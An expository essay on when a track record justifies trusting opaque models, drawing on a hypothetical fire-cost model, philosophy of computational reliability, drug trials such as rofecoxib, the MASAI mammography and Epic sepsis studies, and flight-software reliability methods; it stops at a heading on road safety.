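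Suppose that 600 of the manager's 1,000 fires were in warehouses and that four cost more than $10 million.

| Process whose reliability is in question | Predictions without a miss | 95% limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the cost of industrial fires | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Predicting the cost of warehouse fires | 600 | 0.5% |
| Predicting the cost of fires above $10 million | 4 | 53% |
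| Predicting the cost of refinery fires | 0 | none |

All four rows describe the same software and the same record. A narrower description fits the next case better but leaves less evidence, and she cannot tell from the record which row to use. When a refinery burns, she looks at the bottom row because she knows that refineries hold far more fuel than warehouses, which she did not learn from the model's predictions.

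Underspecification raises the question of whether the track record belongs to the trained network or to the procedure that produced it. If the vendor retrains the fire model next month on the same data with a new random seed, the new version will probably do about as well as the old one on ordinary fires, just as the 50 image classifiers performed about equally well on ordinary images. But the manager would have to relearn anything she knew about how the model handles unusual fires.

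### Running a model at will

The weakest step in Duede's argument is his claim that researchers cannot weed out bad networks because they can't see inside them. D'Amour and colleagues found out which of their networks did badly on pixelated images by running them on such images, without looking inside any of them. The epidemic example shows that even transparency may not help. Nothing in that model is hidden, and a modeller can see that early data determine only the growth rate, but she still needs medical data from patients to learn how long people stay infectious.

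*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) makes a general case for running models over inspecting them as a basis for trust. It distinguishes levels of access to a model, from lowest to highest: not knowing the model exists, knowing of it but being able to run it only in limited ways, being able to run it at will on any input, and also being able to see how it works. The abstract states that running the model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, is neither.

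The argument for sufficiency starts from Shen's claim that trusting a model always means trusting it to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. A contract specifies the data the model will receive, the tasks it must perform on them and what counts as success. Trustworthiness is the probability, given the evidence, that the model will fulfil the contract. Since success depends only on what the model does, someone who can run it on any data and any task has all the access she needs to judge its trustworthiness. The argument for necessity draws on how programmers come to trust software. A programmer can trust a very short program after reading it, but complex programs need tests, and for some programs no amount of reading will settle what they do.

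Shen qualifies both claims in the body of the paper. Running the model is sufficient "in principle," though it may take enormous effort, and it is necessary for "many real problems" but not for simple ones. Shen also grants that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed and help when nobody has specified the contract precisely.

So far the manager has had only a record of the fires that happened to occur. If the vendor lets her run the model, she can also test it on made-up reports of refinery fires. She can multiply the amount of stored fuel by ten and see whether the predicted bill goes up. If it stays at $30 million, she has found a dangerous fault without waiting for a refinery to burn or knowing the correct bill. She can also ask the vendor for 20 copies trained with different seeds. If they agree on warehouses but their predictions for a refinery range from $50 million to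 $3 billion, the training data did not determine the refinery prediction, and she should trust none of them.

But the manager can't produce outcomes at will, as she can outputs. If all 20 copies predict $1.4 billion, she needs the cost of an actual refinery fire to check that figure, and she has none. Shen recognises this difficulty. A user with plenty of data from the intended use can estimate the model's performance directly, but otherwise she has to infer it from tests on other data. Shen advises estimating wherever possible, and gives the example of medical models that developers tested on one hospital's patients and wrongly expected to work at another. For rare, large losses, the manager will nearly always have to infer, so the claim that running the model is sufficient is of little help to her.

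Tests that she chooses herself can show that a fault exists, but not how often it will matter, because she did not draw the cases at random from real fires. She will also test only for the faults that occur to her. The passive record, by contrast, can show how often the model errs and may include cases that nobody would have thought to invent.

Being able to query the model at will would help her far more if she could get outcomes from another source. Suppose an engineering simulation could calculate the true cost of an imaginary refinery fire. She could then test the model on 1,000 varied refinery fires, and if it passed every time, she could put its miss rate on such fires below 0.3%. If one fire in 5,000 is at a refinery, she would need a passive record of about 5 million fires to support the same conclusion. But she would then need a reason to trust the simulation.

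### Reliability without transparency

Computational reliabilism began as an answer to that problem. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept that no human can follow every step of a large simulation, but argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is a reliable process. Goldman did not require a believer to show that her methods are reliable. Durán and Formanek depart from him here because they think this fails to explain why scientists go to such trouble to test simulations. If a scientist cites a method as evidence that a simulation is reliable, they require her to be able to give reasons for trusting that method too. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

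They name four sources of reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with the world. Validation comes closest to a track record.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that very different models share. Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one that followed individuals and one that treated each region's population as uniform, agreed closely on when infections would peak. The second put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher.
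- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. This concerns techniques that programmers have used before, such as a way of laying out a network, and not the past outputs of a single model.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself. Climate science nevertheless depends on it heavily because data for validation are scarce.

Robustness analysis explains why agreement among 50 copies of a network is such weak evidence. The copies differed only in their random seed, so they could easily make the same mistake. The Italian simulations were unlikely to do so because they had different structures and drew on different data.

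Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the approach to machine learning and holds that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a propensity, meaning what the algorithm would do over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up. The evidence for it is again technical testing, the science built into the algorithm and other researchers' scrutiny, none of which requires seeing inside the algorithm.

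The software that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces had technical evidence in its favour besides its high accuracy. When its makers retrained it on photographs they had labelled at random, its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggested that it had not merely memorised its data, but did not show that faces are connected with crime.

Durán's favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data early in the Covid-19 pandemic and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment. The system incorporated known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the system's users largely accepted the concern. Further laboratory tests then supported the original proposal, by which point the users had much more to go on than the system's past successes.

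An algorithm can also have an accurate record and still be unfit for its purpose. A network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Durán accepts that this was statistically correct. But doctors assumed that the predictions compared patients who had received the same care, when care had differed from patient to patient. If a hospital relied on the low scores to send asthmatics home, it would cause a distribution shift by taking away the care that may have made the scores accurate.

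Durán and Duede both deny that past accuracy is enough to justify trust in an opaque model, but both think that scientists can rely on such models anyway. Durán believes that ordinary scientific practice already provides the additional evidence, whereas Duede thinks that the justification will turn out to be of a new kind. Durán's view, computational reliabilism, is more useful to someone who has to decide now, because it identifies where to look for the additional evidence.

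Durán acknowledges that he has no method for weighing the indicators or resolving conflicts between them, so his theory does not settle how much evidence the manager needs. He defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time, and the fire model could meet that definition while being wrong about every refinery. An upper limit on the loss would help the manager most, and engineers could work it out from what a refinery contains. Durán counts such scientific knowledge as evidence, but his theory gives it no special weight.

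### Who answers for the output

Smart and colleagues accept the reliabilist case for believing a reliable model's predictions, but they deny that reliability justifies acting on a prediction when doing so will change someone's life. Their main example is COMPAS, software that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend and influences decisions about release. Even if COMPAS correctly predicts how many of 10,000 similar prisoners will be arrested again, an individual prisoner can't tell it about circumstances that set him apart from the others or hold it responsible for a mistake.

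They conclude that morally serious uses require contestability (people can challenge an output) and accountability (a human must answer for it). Since the model can provide neither, the institution that uses it has to build both into the procedures around it. These procedures don't have to make the model transparent. For example, a parole board could hear a prisoner's objections and overrule his score without knowing how the software produced it.

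Such procedures may also improve the record, since successful challenges reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. They help much less with rare disasters. If the insurer sets aside $30 million for a $2 billion fire and collapses, its clients can challenge the decision and the regulator can hold the manager responsible, but neither action will pay for the refinery.

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen sees missing accountability as a problem within science too. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they cannot check. On a widely held view, this is acceptable because those colleagues can be held to account and so can be trusted. An opaque AI system is not an agent and cannot be held to account, so Koskinen argues that philosophers have no satisfactory theory of scientists' dependence on one. If the fire model is wrong about a refinery, the vendor can answer for how it trained and tested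 the model, but nobody can answer for the reasoning behind the prediction, because nobody knows what it was.

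## Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Lithium has steadied the moods of people with bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and nobody is sure why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used both drugs as examples in what is probably the strongest case for relying on results alone. He argues that medicine accepts treatments on evidence that they work, so it should accept an opaque diagnostic system on evidence that it is accurate.

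London traces the expectation that experts explain themselves to fields like structural engineering, where engineers can say why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors know far fewer of the causes of disease, and plausible theories have led them to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, reasoning that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, until trials showed the theory was false. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, then stopped the trial early because more of them developed the disease and died than in the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though researchers had reason to expect each one to work.

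Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. Patients in a clinic tend to differ from those in trials, and doctors adjust for age or other illnesses in ways they can't fully explain. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because it is harder to understand, some patients will go undiagnosed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

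He still asks for much more than a good record. He would restrict each system to the tasks it has been validated for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should find out where the system fails and test it against ordinary care before hospitals adopt it, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. By that standard, a hospital shouldn't use the pneumonia network that rated asthmatics as low-risk to decide who needs intensive care, because it hasn't been validated for that decision.

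Other bioethicists reverse London's charge. They argue that patients benefit from a diagnosis only if their doctors interpret it properly and the patients accept it, so a less accurate system that doctors understand may do more good. That could well be true of some systems, but it is a prediction about results, which researchers can test by comparing patients whose doctors use one system with patients whose doctors use the other.

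### What a randomised trial adds

The claims manager can compare each of her model's predictions with the final bill, but a doctor who gives a drug to 1,000 patients and sees 800 recover can't see how many would have recovered without it. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or the usual treatment. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be. Randomisation tends to balance the other causes of recovery between the groups, including causes that nobody has thought of. Researchers therefore don't have to know what those causes are, which makes trials well suited to treatments that nobody understands.

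Researchers also choose the main outcome in advance. If a drug does nothing and they look at 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit. Duede noted that nobody knows how many failed attempts are missing from deep learning's general record of success. Public registration helps with this problem in drug trials, because outsiders can at least see that a registered trial began, even if the company abandons it.

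The trial's rules also set who may take part, so doctors know which patients the result describes. Those patients are often younger and healthier than the ones who later take the drug. A doctor treating an 85-year-old with kidney failure therefore has a milder version of the manager's problem with refineries, because any two human bodies have more in common than a refinery and a warehouse.

### A harm that 3,000 patients do not show

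Randomising a trial does not make a rare harm more likely to appear. By the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

| True rate of the harm | Chance that 3,000 patients include no case | Expected cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 333 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
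| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |

For the fire model, a limit on how often disasters happen was of little use without a limit on their size. In medicine the size is already limited, because each patient treated can add at most one death. Suppose trials rule out any unseen fatal harm that strikes more than 1 patient in 1,000, and also show that the drug saves 10 lives per 1,000. Doctors can then justify prescribing it even if the unseen harm is that common. The argument is much weaker for a headache pill, whose benefits may not outweigh one death in 1,000.

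One patient's liver failure doesn't normally make another's more likely, either. (Antibiotics are an exception, since they breed resistant bacteria that can infect people who never took them.) All the patients do take the same drug, so a single flaw in it could harm 10,000 of 10 million users. But the victims fall ill over months or years. If regulators notice the first few hundred, they can protect most of the others, whereas the first refinery fire may bankrupt the insurer.

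This protection fails when the harm is slow to appear. Doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, from the 1940s until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. By then many children had been exposed to it before birth.

### Rofecoxib

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach, so they can cause bleeding ulcers. Rofecoxib mainly blocks the other enzyme, COX-2. About 5,000 patients took part in the trials before approval, most for months rather than years.

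The harm turned out to be heart attacks, which some patients will have on any drug. Researchers therefore had to detect an increase, which is harder than noticing a first case. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack each year and a drug doubles that rate. If researchers follow 1,500 patients without the drug and 1,500 with it for three months, they can expect about 4 heart attacks in the first group and 7 or 8 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over three years they can expect about 45 and 90, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

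In 2000 Merck's VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so the result could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. The FDA added the findings to the drug's label in 2002, and patients kept taking it.

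APPROVe, a trial that Merck ran to see whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel, compared the drug with a placebo. Among 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

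Regulators' oldest way of monitoring drugs is to collect doctors' reports of suspected side effects. It works best for illnesses that are otherwise rare. None of the roughly 2,500 patients in the main trials of the diabetes drug troglitazone had liver failure, but doctors reported dozens of cases after its approval in 1997, and its maker withdrew it from the US market in 2000. Such reports are much worse at revealing extra heart attacks, because when an elderly patient has a heart attack, the doctor seldom suspects a painkiller. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug.

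Partly in response to Vioxx, Congress passed a law in 2007 that told the FDA to build a system for searching insurance claims and medical records. Analysts can use it to compare people who take one drug with similar people who take another, although without randomisation the two groups may differ in ways that the records don't capture. The law also allowed the FDA to demand new studies from companies after approval. Based on the findings, the agency can strengthen a warning, restrict who may take the drug or seek its withdrawal. Doctors who accept a drug on results alone are relying on this oversight after approval as well as on the original trials.

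### Do causal claims need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that trials and other statistical evidence aren't normally enough to establish a cause in medicine. On their view, doctors need evidence that the supposed cause changes how often the effect occurs, and evidence of a mechanism that connects the two. They need both kinds because a correlation may be due to a third factor that affects the supposed cause and the effect, and a known mechanism may make no overall difference if another one cancels it out.

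The Russo–Williamson thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, but not a full account of how it works. Lithium is not an obvious counterexample, because psychiatrists have good reason to think that it acts on the brain, even though they disagree about how.

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Many colleagues remained unconvinced, partly because he couldn't offer a mechanism they found credible. The case seems to support the thesis as a description of how doctors think, but it is poor support for the thesis as advice, because his colleagues were wrong and women died as a result.

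Defenders of trials, such as the philosopher Jeremy Howick, reply that good comparative studies alone have established the benefits of many treatments, and that reasoning from mechanisms has often misled doctors. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that predict sudden death. Doctors used to prescribe encainide and flecainide to suppress those beats. When a trial called CAST randomised about 1,500 patients to one of these drugs or a placebo, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo.

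Some defenders of the thesis answer that a trial can be evidence of a mechanism. If a large, well-run trial finds a difference that chance and bias can't explain, something must connect the drug to the outcome. This answer makes the thesis easier to accept but also makes it a much weaker objection to trials.

Howick's side has the stronger argument about the average effect on the kind of patient who took part in the trial. Mechanisms matter more where the trial has little or no data. By 1999 Garret FitzGerald and his colleagues had found that drugs like rofecoxib suppress a substance that inhibits blood clots but not one that promotes them. This was a reason to look for heart attacks before VIGOR reported any, though it didn't prove that rofecoxib caused them. Knowing how much fuel a refinery holds likewise gives the claims manager a reason to look for a danger before it appears in the record,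 and under computational reliabilism such knowledge also counts as evidence.

### Software that reads mammograms

A large trial has now tested London's standard in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

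In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the software also marked suspicious areas on the image.

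The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Researchers had to wait for these diagnoses, but a record of only the cancers found at screening would have left out those that both the software and the radiologists missed.

Doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than under standard screening. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support narrowly met the limit of 1.20. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since a ratio of 1 is well inside the interval. The interval is wide even with 106,000 women because its width depends mainly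 on the number of interval cancers, which was only 175.

Other results were more clearly favourable. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who didn't have cancer. With AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. But most of the additional ones were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes as a sign of real benefit.

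Researchers learned all this without having to know how the software arrives at its scores, as London would expect. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't justify letting the software read alone. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes that the mammography equipment came from a single vendor. The results also may not carry over exactly to an updated model. The trial used version 1.7 of the software, and when researchers in Norway compared it with version 2.1, the older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%.

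The trial could also have missed a rare kind of tumour. If it affects one woman in 100,000, the AI group of about 53,000 more likely than not included no case. If the software always gave that tumour a low score, every clinic using it would remove the second radiologist in those cases. The harm would still come one patient at a time, and clinics that kept counting interval cancers might notice it. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a larger test, a £10 million programme planned to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

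### A sepsis score away from home

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted another opaque system, a model that predicts sepsis, on much weaker evidence. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2018 model as a form of logistic regression, a fairly simple technique. It was a black box to hospitals mainly because it was proprietary.

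Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays there and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct.

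University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap mainly to how Epic had defined success, rather than to differences between patients. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore be scored as correct for recognising sepsis that doctors had already recognised, and a larger record of the same kind would have been just as misleading. When the Michigan researchers discarded scores from after a clinician had acted, much of the apparent accuracy disappeared.

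Performance also varied from hospital to hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs in outside studies ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two Texas emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

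Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. This time the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But when the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely use another hospital's threshold. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

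The new figures may also somewhat overstate the model's performance. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so the model could help create the cases it appears to predict. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small, although doctors at all four sites had already been receiving alerts from the old version.

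A mediocre predictor may still help patients if its warnings get a busy team to look again. A randomised trial of Epic's early warnings at a Cleveland hospital gave a more hopeful result than the accuracy studies. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises the trial, which included 598 emergency patients with sepsis. When staff received the warnings, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital, out of 28, rose from 22.5 to 24.1. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told Case Western Reserve University that earlier studies had judged the score "in isolation".

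But this was one hospital, and the system also alerted a pharmacist automatically, which may account for some of the gain. A review for AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, found no good evidence that sepsis prediction tools reduce deaths or shorten hospital stays among adults in emergency departments or across hospitals. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, so the better accuracy of Epic's new version is not yet evidence that it saves lives.

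## Flight-control software and driverless cars

A fault in flight-control software can kill everyone on board within minutes, whereas a bad drug usually harms patients one at a time, so doctors have a chance to notice and stop prescribing it. Regulators want each kind of catastrophic software failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm that from experience before an aircraft enters service, so engineers rely mostly on other evidence. Driverless cars face a lower standard, the safety of human drivers. Their record is now long enough to compare with that standard for injuries, but not for deaths.

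### One failure in a billion hours

The figure comes from accident statistics. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and that the target was fewer than one. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, such as losing all control of the elevators, dividing the target equally among them allows each condition to cause one accident per billion flight hours.

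That is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a failure this rare still has about a 10% chance of happening in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years of service. Each aircraft also has many systems that could fail.

By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure before the record alone could show such a rate. A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to log that many. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would log only about 100 million hours in its 30 years, a thirtieth of the requirement.

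In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated the expected wait for the first failure in laboratory tests of a system that just met this target. The wait would be 1.1 million years with one computer on test and 114 years with 10,000. These systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

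Running tests faster than real time helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to finish in about 16 months. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs per second, so faster testing saves little time.

Testers can also fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would cause a failure so rarely that testers would need hundreds of thousands of years to find it. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large real-world systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error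 only once in 5,000 years of running.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should expect of a program that has never failed. Suppose she starts with no idea of its failure rate, and the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of running for another 9,000. The claims manager's 1,000 clean predictions would likewise give her about an even chance of 1,000 more. An observer who starts from ignorance must see a billion clean hours before assigning an even chance to a billion more.

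A different mathematical definition of "ignorance" would change these numbers somewhat, but it would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini describe a program that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, when its developers can test it for only 1,000. To accept the program after a clean test, the developers would essentially have to believe it was that good before testing began, so nearly all their confidence would come from whatever justified that belief.

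### Design rules, proof and backups

In practice, the number has not applied to software. Littlewood and Strigini note that the American requirement excluded software faults. Industry guidelines for avionics software set no numerical limit either, because their drafters did not trust any available method of estimating how likely errors were to remain. They prescribed good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini consider this far short of the assurance needed, because the risk analysis behind the requirement does not exempt software. IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, does recommend statistical testing for its most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

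Regulators sometimes do the same with hardware. The US Federal Aviation Administration exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability requirement because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate its probability. Under its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency accepts particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead.

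For software, the design rules include keeping programs simple, changing proven designs in small steps, and separating the functions that could cause a catastrophe from the rest. Such rules improve safety less for software than for bridges. An engineer can build a bridge to hold twice its expected load, and it will hold lighter loads too. But a program that handles 40 aircraft correctly may still fail with 20 if those 20 produce a combination of inputs that its designers overlooked.

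A mathematical proof can cover every combination. Engineers write down exactly what the program must do and then prove that the code does it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof can contain a mistake, although better tools should make that less likely. They also warn that it shows only that the program meets its written description, which may be wrong about what the aircraft needs.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much the second difficulty can matter. Its flight-control computers could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed within two years of the model entering service, killing 346 people. The software had done what its specification required, so a proof that it met the specification would not have prevented either crash. Congress later told the FAA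 to pay more attention to how manufacturers document failures and the time pilots need to respond, which the 2024 guidance does.

Another option is to make sure that no program has to be so reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it has to act. A plant that needs more protection must have a separate safety system. Testers can demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000 in a reasonable time, since the rule of three requires only 30,000 successful trials.

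### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Backups can also be programs. Separate teams write versions from the same specification, the computers run all of them, and a voting device picks the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one run in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. In Butler and Finelli's example, where the programs run once a second, each version fails about every 280 hours, but the combined system fails about once in 90 million hours.

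The improvement depends on independence. Butler and Finelli show that without it, the chance that the system fails in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in 1984 and published their full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

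Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. That rate is consistent with its acceptance test, because passing 200 tests shows only that a program fails less than 1.5% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They failed together on 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed at once.

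Different students made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles, which can give a wrong answer when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

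Two versions of a program can fail together even when their programmers make no mistake in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they do so on one in 10,000.

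Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result. That result does not show that extra versions are useless. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson say only that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one.

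Comparing two versions of a program can also reveal errors. If the two programs that controlled the flaps and slats of the Airbus A310 gave different outputs, the system disconnected itself and the crew used backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, a mismatch turned the signals red. This works only when a safe state is available, and it misses the error if both programs give the same wrong answer.

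Engineers can't establish independence by watching for joint failures, either. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail together once in 10 million hours. If they were independent, they would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. Yet testers who ran the pair for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might conclude that the versions were independent.

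The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that interest in the method has revived because language models can write extra versions cheaply. But if one model writes them all, the versions are very likely to share mistakes, and they may well have more in common than the 27 students' versions did.

### A modest argument and a long record

None of these methods proves that a program is safe enough, but together they may make it fairly likely. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and their colleagues developed a way to combine such an argument with operating experience, now called conservative Bayesian inference. In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, engineers must say how likely they think each possible failure rate is. In the conservative version, they state only the probabilities they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable values for the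 rest.

Suppose the design and proofs justify 90% confidence that a program has no fault that could cause a catastrophe, and aircraft using it then fly a million hours without a catastrophe. How likely are they to fly another million hours without one?

The engineers have said nothing about the failure rate if the program does contain such a fault. If the rate were high, it would probably have caused a catastrophe already. If it were very low, it would probably not cause one in the next million hours either. The worst rate lies in between, at about one failure in 1.4 million hours, and a program with that rate has a 49% chance of surviving each million hours. The calculation is then:

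- The chance of surviving the first million hours is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49, or about 0.949.
- The chance of surviving both millions is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49², or about 0.924.
- The chance of surviving the second million after surviving the first is 0.924/0.949, or about 97%.

Someone with no prior knowledge would have put it at 50%. Even for the next 10 million hours, the worst case is about 93%. An airline could therefore begin with a few aircraft and add more as failure-free hours accumulate, accepting a small risk at each stage.

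By the same method, the engineers would still need about 750 million failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. The argument about design has reduced the requirement from 3 billion hours, but 750 million is still more than seven times what the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly in its lifetime.

If the engineers could defend only 50% instead of 90%, the chance of surviving the second million hours would fall to 83%. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for judging a development method by its past results. If we start from ignorance, n successes in n projects justify a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. Eight successes would give the engineers their 90%, provided the projects were similar to this one and someone had established that they succeeded. For the reasons above, nobody could have established their success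 by testing alone.

### Injuries and deaths on the road

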